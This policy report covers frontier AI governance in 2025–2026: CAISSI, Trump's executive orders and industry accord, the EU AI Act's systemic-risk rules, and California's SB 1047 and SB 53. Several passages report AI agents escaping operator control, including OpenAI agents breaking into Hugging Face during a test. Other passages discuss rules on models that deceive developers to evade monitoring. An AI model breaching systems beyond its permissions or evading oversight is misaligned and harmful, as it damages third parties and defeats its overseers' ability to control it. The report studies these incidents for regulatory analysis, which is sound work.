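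In August members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems. In October CAISSI, working with two federal security agencies, issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break out of their operators' controls during training or testing, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. These practices give developers general advice, which does not replace findings about named models.

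CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* also relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Some people quoted by Associated Press fear that political staff will soften findings to suit the industry, while others think CAISSI could gain influence and money from the move, and both could happen. Britain's institute has done far better even though it also sits inside government without a statute of its own, so the lack of a statute cannot fully explain CAISSI's weaker position. British ministers of both parties wanted their institute and funded it, while Trump's officials kept CAISSI but gave it little support.

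### Trump's orders on state laws and frontier models

With Biden's order gone, the main American rules on frontier AI came from the states, and Trump tried to stop those as well. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He argued that companies could not compete with China while following fifty different sets of rules.

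Such an executive order cannot override a state law, which only Congress or a court can do, so it has to work through lawsuits and pressure. The Justice Department has since joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The White House also opposed a Utah bill on frontier AI.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company offered it only to selected partners. Trump's officials then prepared an order on frontier models. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says that Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology executives and from David Sacks, an investor who had been his AI adviser until earlier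 that year. An earlier draft had asked companies for 90 days of access to new models, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The version he signed on June 2 asked for no more than 30 days.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models. Congress could still create such a requirement.

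*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service analysis for members of Congress, notes that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, welcomed the new order but told reporters that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled," according to Newsday. He has a point, though the new order only partly recreates the old one. Trump's test measures capability directly, whereas Biden's order used a count of computing operations as a stopgap. But Trump's test covers only cyberattacks, not biological weapons or loss of control, and companies don't have to take part.

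### The accord of September 2026 and Jay Clayton

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned about the technology. On September 29 Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Musk for xAI. The accord is formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

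In the accord, the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a committee of each board to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it. But its text adds that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations," as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

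On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, then served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, and became director of national intelligence in August 2026. He has never worked in the technology industry. The other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. They have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the federal government should do. Under their charter, they must also recommend better ways to respond to AI incidents, but within the government's existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

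On November 5 the Justice Department set up its own task force, aimed at foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters who misuse American AI, as Engadget reported in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). On December 3 officials met the six companies to set deadlines for the accord. According to the White House's account in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process to ensure that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways, all by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has kept its commitments, but the White House announced no penalty for missing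 them.

### Whether this administration has a champion

Clayton defends the administration's approach by arguing that the United States must lead in AI. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, because adversaries with better AI would add to every other danger, while a country in the lead is better able to deal with them (AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026)). He has also called a pause a bad strategy because other countries would carry on. Trump adds that existing criminal law can deal with people who misuse AI. A practical argument for voluntary testing is that companies that trust the government may show it more, and sooner, than a statute could make them.

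The argument about China is serious when the danger is a hostile state. It does little to address the danger that drew attention in 2026, when American companies lost control of their own agents in the United States. Being ahead of China did not prevent that, and prosecutors cannot charge a model with a crime.

Critics also doubt that the system is voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, points out that in June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. It considers this licensing without a licensing law. If so, companies are being compelled in a way Trump promised they would not be, and the public lacks the published criteria and rights of appeal that a statute would normally provide. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute,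 told Associated Press that such consequential decisions need a public explanation and are not getting one.

By December 2026 no official in the administration was clearly championing a binding measure or a public institution to prevent catastrophic harm. Trump comes closest, because he signed and promoted both the order and the accord. But he weakened the order after the industry complained, and the accord is not binding. Sacks has backed the laboratory heads who want to slow down, though only by telling them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026)), and he no longer runs AI policy. Kratsios and Cairncross oversee the testing of models, which is useful but does not amount to campaigning for a measure.

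The best argument against this verdict is the NSA's classified test, a new government function that could help prevent major cyberattacks. Whoever got it into the June order did some of what a champion does, but without publicly taking responsibility for it. Clayton could still become a champion if his report, due in early 2027, recommends binding rules. So far he has described his task as keeping the United States ahead.

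## The European Parliament's co-rapporteurs and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union passed a law on frontier AI, which neither Sunak nor Biden did. Its AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, puts legal duties on the companies that build the most capable models and lets the European Commission fine them. The European Parliament's co-rapporteurs, Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led its negotiations on the Act. They deserve much of the credit for the rules on these models, but national governments and Commission officials supplied important parts of the text.

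### What a rapporteur can do

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. The elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, then amend the proposal, and it becomes law only if both approve the same text. A parliamentary committee takes charge of the proposal and appoints one of its members as rapporteur. The rapporteur drafts Parliament's amendments, negotiates them with "shadow rapporteurs" from the other political groups, and leads Parliament's side in the trilogue, a series of closed meetings with the Council and the Commission.

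A rapporteur has a lot of influence over a law's wording but little over whether anyone proposes it. An American legislator can introduce a bill that nobody else wants, whereas a rapporteur works on a text that the Commission already wants to pass. This makes a law much more likely, though the text still needs a majority in Parliament and the consent of enough governments.

Benifei was at first the only lead rapporteur, for the Internal Market committee. Other committees objected, because the proposal also covered matters such as police use of facial recognition. In December 2021 the leaders of Parliament's political groups settled the dispute by putting the Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees jointly in charge. The Civil Liberties committee chose Tudorache, a former Romanian interior minister who was chairing Parliament's special committee on AI. The two men then wrote a single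 report, which their committees debated and voted on together.

### How general-purpose models entered the law

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. Thierry Breton, the French commissioner for the internal market, was responsible for it. His officials sorted AI systems by intended use, so software for ranking job applicants counted as high-risk and a spam filter did not. They wrote no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use.

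Benifei and Tudorache's draft report of April 2022 contained no amendments on general-purpose AI, as Open Future's *IMCO LIBE draft report* points out. Its main changes, which the committees discussed that May, included a longer list of high-risk uses, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'*. The governments acted sooner. France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, proposed duties for general-purpose systems, and the Council's position of December 2022 included some but left the details for the Commission to write later.

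The co-rapporteurs took up the issue in earnest after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023 they and ten colleagues published a letter promising rules specifically for foundation models. They were responding to a widely signed call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. They found parts of that call alarmist but agreed that the systems needed urgent political attention. They asked President Biden and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to convene a world summit on the subject.

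Parliament adopted its position on June 14, 2023, by 499 votes to 28. The position would have required developers of foundation models of any size to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts in testing, and register their models in an EU database. Catastrophic risk was at most one concern among several. The co-rapporteurs count as champions under this report's definition because they led the push for binding rules for the most capable models, though neither made preventing catastrophe his main cause.

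### The resistance of France, Germany and Italy

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and proposed a compromise with stricter duties for more powerful models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the talks progressed until November, when Germany, France and Italy turned against the compromise under pressure from their own AI companies. The firm warned that the reversal could endanger the whole Act. Those companies included Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. One of Mistral's advisers was Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022.

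In a joint paper, the three governments opposed legal regulation of foundation models and called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of untested norms, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. At first, there would be no penalties for breaking a code, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023).

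Their position had some merit, because a law that regulates uses does not have to regulate the technology itself, and in 2023 nobody had much experience of writing standards for foundation models. But such a law misses dangers in the model itself, as Narayan's point-of-use rules in Britain do. And if developers have no duties, smaller companies that build products on their models are responsible for flaws they cannot see or fix.

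Breton took Parliament's side on this. He said publicly that Mistral was defending its business and not the general interest, even though he was French and his own government was supporting the company. Commission officials then drafted a compromise that kept Spain's tiers but weakened the rules overall. According to Taylor Wessing, it became the basis for the remaining talks.

### What the co-rapporteurs won and conceded

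The last round began on December 6, 2023, and ended two days later after about 36 hours of negotiation. Tudorache later joked that "we did not deserve to suffer so much" (Eunews, 2024). Carme Artigas, Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, negotiated for the Council.

Parliament won binding duties, with fines, for the developers of general-purpose models. In return, the co-rapporteurs gave up on requiring every developer to assess and reduce risks. Most developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Only those whose models pose "systemic risk" have substantial safety duties, and they can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The law therefore provides for the codes that the three governments wanted, but a company that does not sign one still has the legal duties.

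Credit for this is hard to divide. The tiers came from Artigas's government and the compromise text from the Commission, while Parliament's negotiators mainly contributed by refusing to accept codes alone. That refusal carried some risk, because Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the EU's population and needed only one more government to block the Act under the Council's voting rules. But ambassadors from all 27 states approved the text in February 2024, and Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46.

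### The 10^25 threshold and the duties above it

Under the Act, systemic risk is large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as examples easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. This is broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out discrimination and disinformation.

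The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The criteria, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII*, include the model's size, benchmark performance and number of users.

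The developer of such a model has four main duties beyond those of other developers:

- to evaluate the model, including with red-team tests;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, a part of the Commission;
- to protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack.

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the run needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 operations. On 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the run would last about 69 days and cross the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations on day 29.

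The company does not have until day 29 to find this out. Developers must notify the AI Office within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. As the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, the Act's authors expected companies to know early. The company may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the four duties apply. If the company neglects them and has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of that, or €60 million. (For a smaller company the ceiling is €15 million, even if that is more than 3%.)

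Neither Biden's reporting duty nor California's SB 53 would have covered the same model, because their threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's. The EU also requires more of the company, since Biden required only reports. But the Act does not require a developer to get a licence before release, and it leaves the developer much of the judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

### Benifei, the code of practice and the rules without their other authors

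Tudorache's term in Parliament ended in July 2024, before any of these duties applied. Breton resigned from the Commission that September, accusing von der Leyen of questionable governance after she had asked France to nominate somebody else for the next term. The technology portfolio went to Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish conservative who had not negotiated the AI Act for the Commission. In December 2025 the Trump administration barred Breton from the United States over his part in a different EU law, the Digital Services Act.

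Benifei won re-election and, with the Irish liberal Michael McNamara, became co-chair of the group through which Parliament monitors the Act. The group's first large task was the code of practice, which independent experts were drafting with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. The code's wording would determine what "assess and mitigate" meant. After the first draft in November 2024, the group asked for a clearer method of identifying systemic risk, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*.

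The third draft of the code, in March 2025, required companies to assess a short list of risks that included weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Benifei was the first to sign the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), a protest from people who had negotiated the Act, and Artigas signed too. They wrote that "this was never the intention of the trilogue agreement" and that narrowing a law through a code was undemocratic. Benifei told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have played a part. The Trump administration was by then attacking the EU's digital rules.

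The letter defended the breadth of the systemic-risk rules. It did little for the rules on catastrophic risk, because the experts had kept those compulsory. An advocate worried mainly about engineered pandemics could have been content with the third draft, and would have had reason to fear that a longer list of risks would divide the testers' attention.

The protest seems to have had some effect. Benifei said the final code, published on July 10, 2025, contained important provisions on fundamental rights. He said developers had won enough concessions to have "no excuse not to uphold the Code", according to the IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Yet he and several other members complained that the Commission had allowed late changes that cut public transparency and weakened risk assessment. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral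 and OpenAI have signed the code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta refused to sign.

That same month, more than 40 heads of European companies asked the Commission to suspend parts of the Act for two years, including the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and those rules took effect on August 2, 2025, as planned.

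### The Digital Omnibus of 2026

The Commission gave way on another part of the law, the rules for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that postponed these rules. They now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The systemic-risk rules remained almost unchanged. The law firm Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement* notes that the Commission had proposed no material change to the duties for general-purpose models. The version that Parliament adopted on June 16, 2026, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the same threshold, four duties and fines.

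Three of its smaller changes are relevant here. The Commission can no longer make a code of practice for general-purpose models generally binding. The AI Office gains exclusive authority over most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the power to inspect the company's premises in the EU when investigating those products. The Office must also have "adequate resources", but a clause about the EU's budget procedure means the Office is not guaranteed a particular sum.

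Benifei and McNamara do not seem to have had to fight for the rules during the Omnibus revision, though both were well placed to defend them. McNamara was one of the two rapporteurs on the Omnibus, and Benifei was the social democrats' shadow rapporteur in the Internal Market committee, according to Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*. Two groups on the right tabled fourteen amendments to the final compromise and Parliament adopted none, but there is no sign of a serious campaign against the systemic-risk rules. The clearest defences came a year earlier, with the March letter and the Commission's refusal to grant a delay.

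The outcome is therefore weak evidence of how much a champion in office can protect, and stronger evidence of the advantage of having a law. Biden's successor needed only a signature to remove Biden's reporting duty, whereas an opponent of the EU's rules has to persuade the Commission to propose a change and then get it through both Parliament and the Council. These requirements did not protect the timetable for high-risk systems, though, because the Commission itself wanted to change it.

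### Enforcement since August 2026

For the rules' first year, the Commission could not punish a developer who ignored them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and request corrective measures. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

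Members of Parliament had been impatient for these powers. In May, thirty of them from six political groups warned Virkkunen that Europe was unprepared for models like Anthropic's Mythos, and asked her to secure access to Mythos for the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic had declined to attend a public hearing in Parliament because of the short notice. A Commission spokesman replied that from August the EU would be able to request access to models if it needed to, according to the Croatian tportal report *Europa opet nije za stolom i zaostaje*.

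On August 29 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. A second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Arabic news site Arab48, in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), instead says the replies from more than 30 companies were about safety. Mondaq, which separates the two sets, is probably right, so the number of companies questioned about safety is unknown. The Commission was still reviewing replies in October. A request does not imply that a company has broken the law.

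These are substantial powers for a small staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Its staff must also work with concepts that the companies largely supply. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public classification of such choices so that officials could compare companies. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

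The Act may also not fully cover models that a company has not yet released. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test. In October, Virkkunen responded to doubts about the Act by saying that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the EU has the tools to deal with systems that escape control. That is a fair answer for a model on its way to release, but it is much less convincing for one that a company keeps for its own use, which could be just as dangerous.

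Benifei has meanwhile turned to compensation for harm caused by AI. The Commission abandoned a proposed AI liability directive in 2025. He discussed the gap this left and the case for a new attempt with Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026).

### Two objections to the rules

Critics call the threshold crude, and in a sense it is. Developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computation, so a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations today can outperform one trained with more than that in 2023. Some models above the threshold may also pose no unusual danger.

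The Act describes the threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted as technology changes and supplemented with benchmarks, in a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The threshold therefore determines which developers the Commission looks at first, which is a reasonable use of a crude test. But the safeguard works only if officials use it. The Commission must update the threshold when necessary, but the figure was still 10^25 in the official text of July 27, 2026.

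The other complaint is that the rules burden European companies that are already behind their American rivals. In 2025 twelve European digital associations told the Commission that the reporting requirements in the third draft of the code were still too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Such requirements do burden firms with fewer lawyers more.

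But the strict duties apply only to the developers of the largest models, and most of those are American or Chinese. Mistral, the European company with the most to lose, signed the code. Far more European firms build products on other companies' models, and they benefit from rules that require developers to document and test those models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained after the Hugging Face attack that Europe's response had been "silence", Soares reports. The objection will get stronger if the threshold stays where it is, because cheaper computing power will lead smaller European developers to cross it with models no longer near the frontier.

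## Scott Wiener, from California's vetoed bill to an enacted law and a seat in Congress

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the first American statute aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier AI. In 2024 the California legislature passed his SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which mostly requires developers to disclose what they are doing about the danger. San Francisco elected Wiener to the US House of Representatives in November 2026.

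### How Wiener came to write SB 1047

Many of the people who build frontier models live or work in Wiener's district, and he discussed the technology with researchers and founders there during 2023. That September he introduced SB 294, an outline, so that people could comment before he wrote a full bill. He introduced the full bill, SB 1047, in February 2024.

In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside organisations that propose it or help to write and promote it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on catastrophic risk; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. The third probably cared most about CalCompute, a public computing cluster the bill proposed for academics and start-ups.

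The first version of Wiener's bill would have been hard for any company to satisfy. It required developers to make a "positive safety determination", according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They had to reasonably believe that a model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, even after others modified it. Legislators amended the bill at least nine times between March and August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. They replaced the determination with a duty of reasonable care, and dropped a planned state agency and a criminal penalty for lying to the government. Anthropic had asked for some of the August changes, and later wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

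The Assembly passed the final text by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. FastDemocracy's page of the same title lists the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, and at least two Republicans among the yes votes. Sixteen of the Assembly's 80 members did not vote, which in Sacramento is often a way to oppose a bill without voting no.

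### What the bill required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached Newsom covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that spent over $10 million fine-tuning such a model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, would have become responsible for the resulting model.

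The cost test would have mattered more over time. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second takes about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $1.44 an hour, that work costs $100 million. If the price halved, the same training run would cost $50 million and the bill would no longer cover the model. Wiener could therefore assure small companies that cheaper computing would not bring them under the law, but for the same reason the law could have exempted an equally dangerous model.

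The bill addressed "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, write a safety plan, and be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. Before using the model for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess the danger and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year.

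"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence law. A company meets it by taking the precautions a sensible company would take, so it is not automatically liable for a disaster. The state attorney general could sue for damages and for penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeated violation. The penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

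### The arguments over SB 1047

Supporters argued that the leading companies had already promised to test their models for these dangers, most recently in Seoul that May, and that the bill would hold them to that promise. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, backed the bill, as did Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it.

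The most serious objection concerned open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers learned in training) for anyone to download and alter. A developer cannot recall such a model or supervise its users. Meta and many academics feared that a duty of care covering other people's modifications would make publishing too risky. Wiener's amendments partly addressed this concern. They limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled and shifted responsibility to anyone who spent heavily on fine-tuning. The original developer remained responsible for cheaper modifications. That is arguably the right result if it costs little to strip the safeguards from a model that can help make a weapon, though it would have discouraged some harmless releases too.

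OpenAI argued that national security was a matter for the federal government. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California made a similar case in a letter to Newsom. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, who represented San Francisco, also made this case. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and said it would do California more harm than good. Her opposition made it politically easier for Newsom, a fellow Democrat, to veto the bill. The argument for deferring to Washington has weakened since, because Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law by December 2026.

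### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and gave three main reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He argued that covering only the largest models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He objected that the bill ignored where a company used its model, so strict standards would apply even to basic functions. He also wrote that regulation had to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

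Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress failed to act.

Newsom's first reason, that small models may be dangerous too, is an odd one for a veto because it supports a broader bill. Most of SB 1047's opponents wanted less regulation. His second reason was that rules should depend on how a model is used, but such rules miss dangers in the model itself, as Britain's do. His demand for evidence was stronger, because in 2024 neither side had a measured record of models causing or nearly causing disasters.

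Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. Wiener's bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly, and California's legislature has not overridden a veto since about 1980. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, promised in a joint statement to keep working on AI safety legislation (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

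### How the expert report led to SB 53

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice, to lead a working group on frontier AI. Because Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, it was harder for the industry to dismiss the group's recommendations. The final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency from developers, whistleblower protections, a system for reporting incidents and more third-party checks.

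Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the report Newsom had requested came out. The bill then contained only the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the parts of the old bill that had attracted the least opposition. After the report appeared, Wiener added disclosure duties based on it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the result as adopting key elements of the report, and the law's own findings cite it. To veto the bill, Newsom would have had to reject the advice he had asked for.

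Encode and Economic Security California Action remained sponsors, and the Secure AI Project, which works on catastrophic risk, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*. Anthropic endorsed the bill outright this time. The bill received 59 votes in the Assembly, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, and passed the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

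### The two bills compared

The table sets the text that Newsom vetoed beside the one he signed, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus expensive fine-tuned versions | Training above 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Developers | Every developer of a covered model | Basic duties for all; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
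| Harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, plus comparable harms | More than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Safety plan | Must meet a legal standard of reasonable care | Developer chooses its own standards, publishes them and must follow them |
| Release | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Legal if the developer publishes a report on the model |
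| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and all copies it controls | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty, but developer must disclose how far outsiders took part in its risk assessments |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
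| Use inside the company | Risk assessment before use | Regular summaries of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | Employees generally, plus contractors and advisers who work on risk | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents |
| Cloud providers | Must identify large customers and be able to shut them down | No duty |
| Updating the thresholds | State agency, with approval from a new Board of Frontier Models | Department of Technology advises the legislature |
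| Penalties | Up to 10% of training cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat; damages also possible | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |
| CalCompute | Yes, if the state funds it | Yes, if the state funds it |

The central change is in the safety plan. Under SB 1047 a court could have decided that a company's precautions were inadequate, but under SB 53 it can decide only that the company misled the public, withheld required information or broke its own rules. This gives companies some reason to keep their rules vague, because precise rules are easier to break and so carry more legal risk.

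SB 1047 and SB 53 differ in which incidents developers must report, as well as in the deadlines. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and nobody was hurt. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model acting on its own if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and the break-in probably would have qualified. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it did not have to report the break-in to California.

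SB 53 is easier to enforce than SB 1047 in one respect, because California can fine a company for a missing report or a broken promise before anything has gone wrong. SB 1047's main penalties required harm or an imminent threat. The $1 million limit on fines is small for a company with revenue in the billions, but a public finding that the company had ignored its own safety rules could cost it more.

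SB 53 is a victory compared with the earlier law, which let developers keep their risk assessments entirely to themselves. But it is a large retreat from SB 1047, because it dropped the provision that would have let California declare a model too dangerous to release. Wiener probably got about as much as he could in 2025, since the legislature had already passed the stronger bill in 2024 and the governor who vetoed it was still in office. SB 53 also gave other states a text to copy or strengthen, as New York soon did.

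### Why Wiener could do this

Wiener's state Senate seat was fairly safe, so an AI company had little hope of removing him by spending money against him there. He won the seat narrowly in 2016 (San Francisco Examiner, *Scott Wiener declares victory against Jackie Fielder in state Senate race*), but in 2020 he took 59.1% of the vote against a democratic socialist (SF Weekly, *Wiener Bests Fielder, Keeps State Senate Seat*). California's term limits would have ended his time in the state Senate in 2028 in any case.

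He was also used to losing bills and bringing them back. By the 2020 election he had proposed 228 bills, more than any other sitting state senator, and passed 27. SB 50, which would have allowed denser housing near public transport, failed, but he kept returning to the subject and in 2025 passed a law with much the same purpose. SB 53 followed the same pattern, as a narrower bill introduced after an earlier one was vetoed. He also had experience regulating a technology industry at state level, having written California's net neutrality law in 2018 after federal regulators abandoned their own rules.

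Wiener's work on many other subjects gave him allies who did not care about AI. Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* reports that he has written more than 100 laws, on subjects from drug prices to transgender rights. By 2026 he chaired the Senate's budget committee, according to California Insider's *Wiener, Chan to Face Off in November for Pelosi’s House Seat*, and colleagues tend to listen to a senator who influences the budget. A state senator has only a small personal staff, so the sponsors' technical knowledge probably mattered too.

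*Friends or Foes* found that environmental bills in Congress did better with moderate sponsors. The sponsor's ideology seems to have mattered less in Wiener's case. He is among the more liberal members of the California legislature, but Democrats hold about three-quarters of its seats, so its median member is fairly liberal too.
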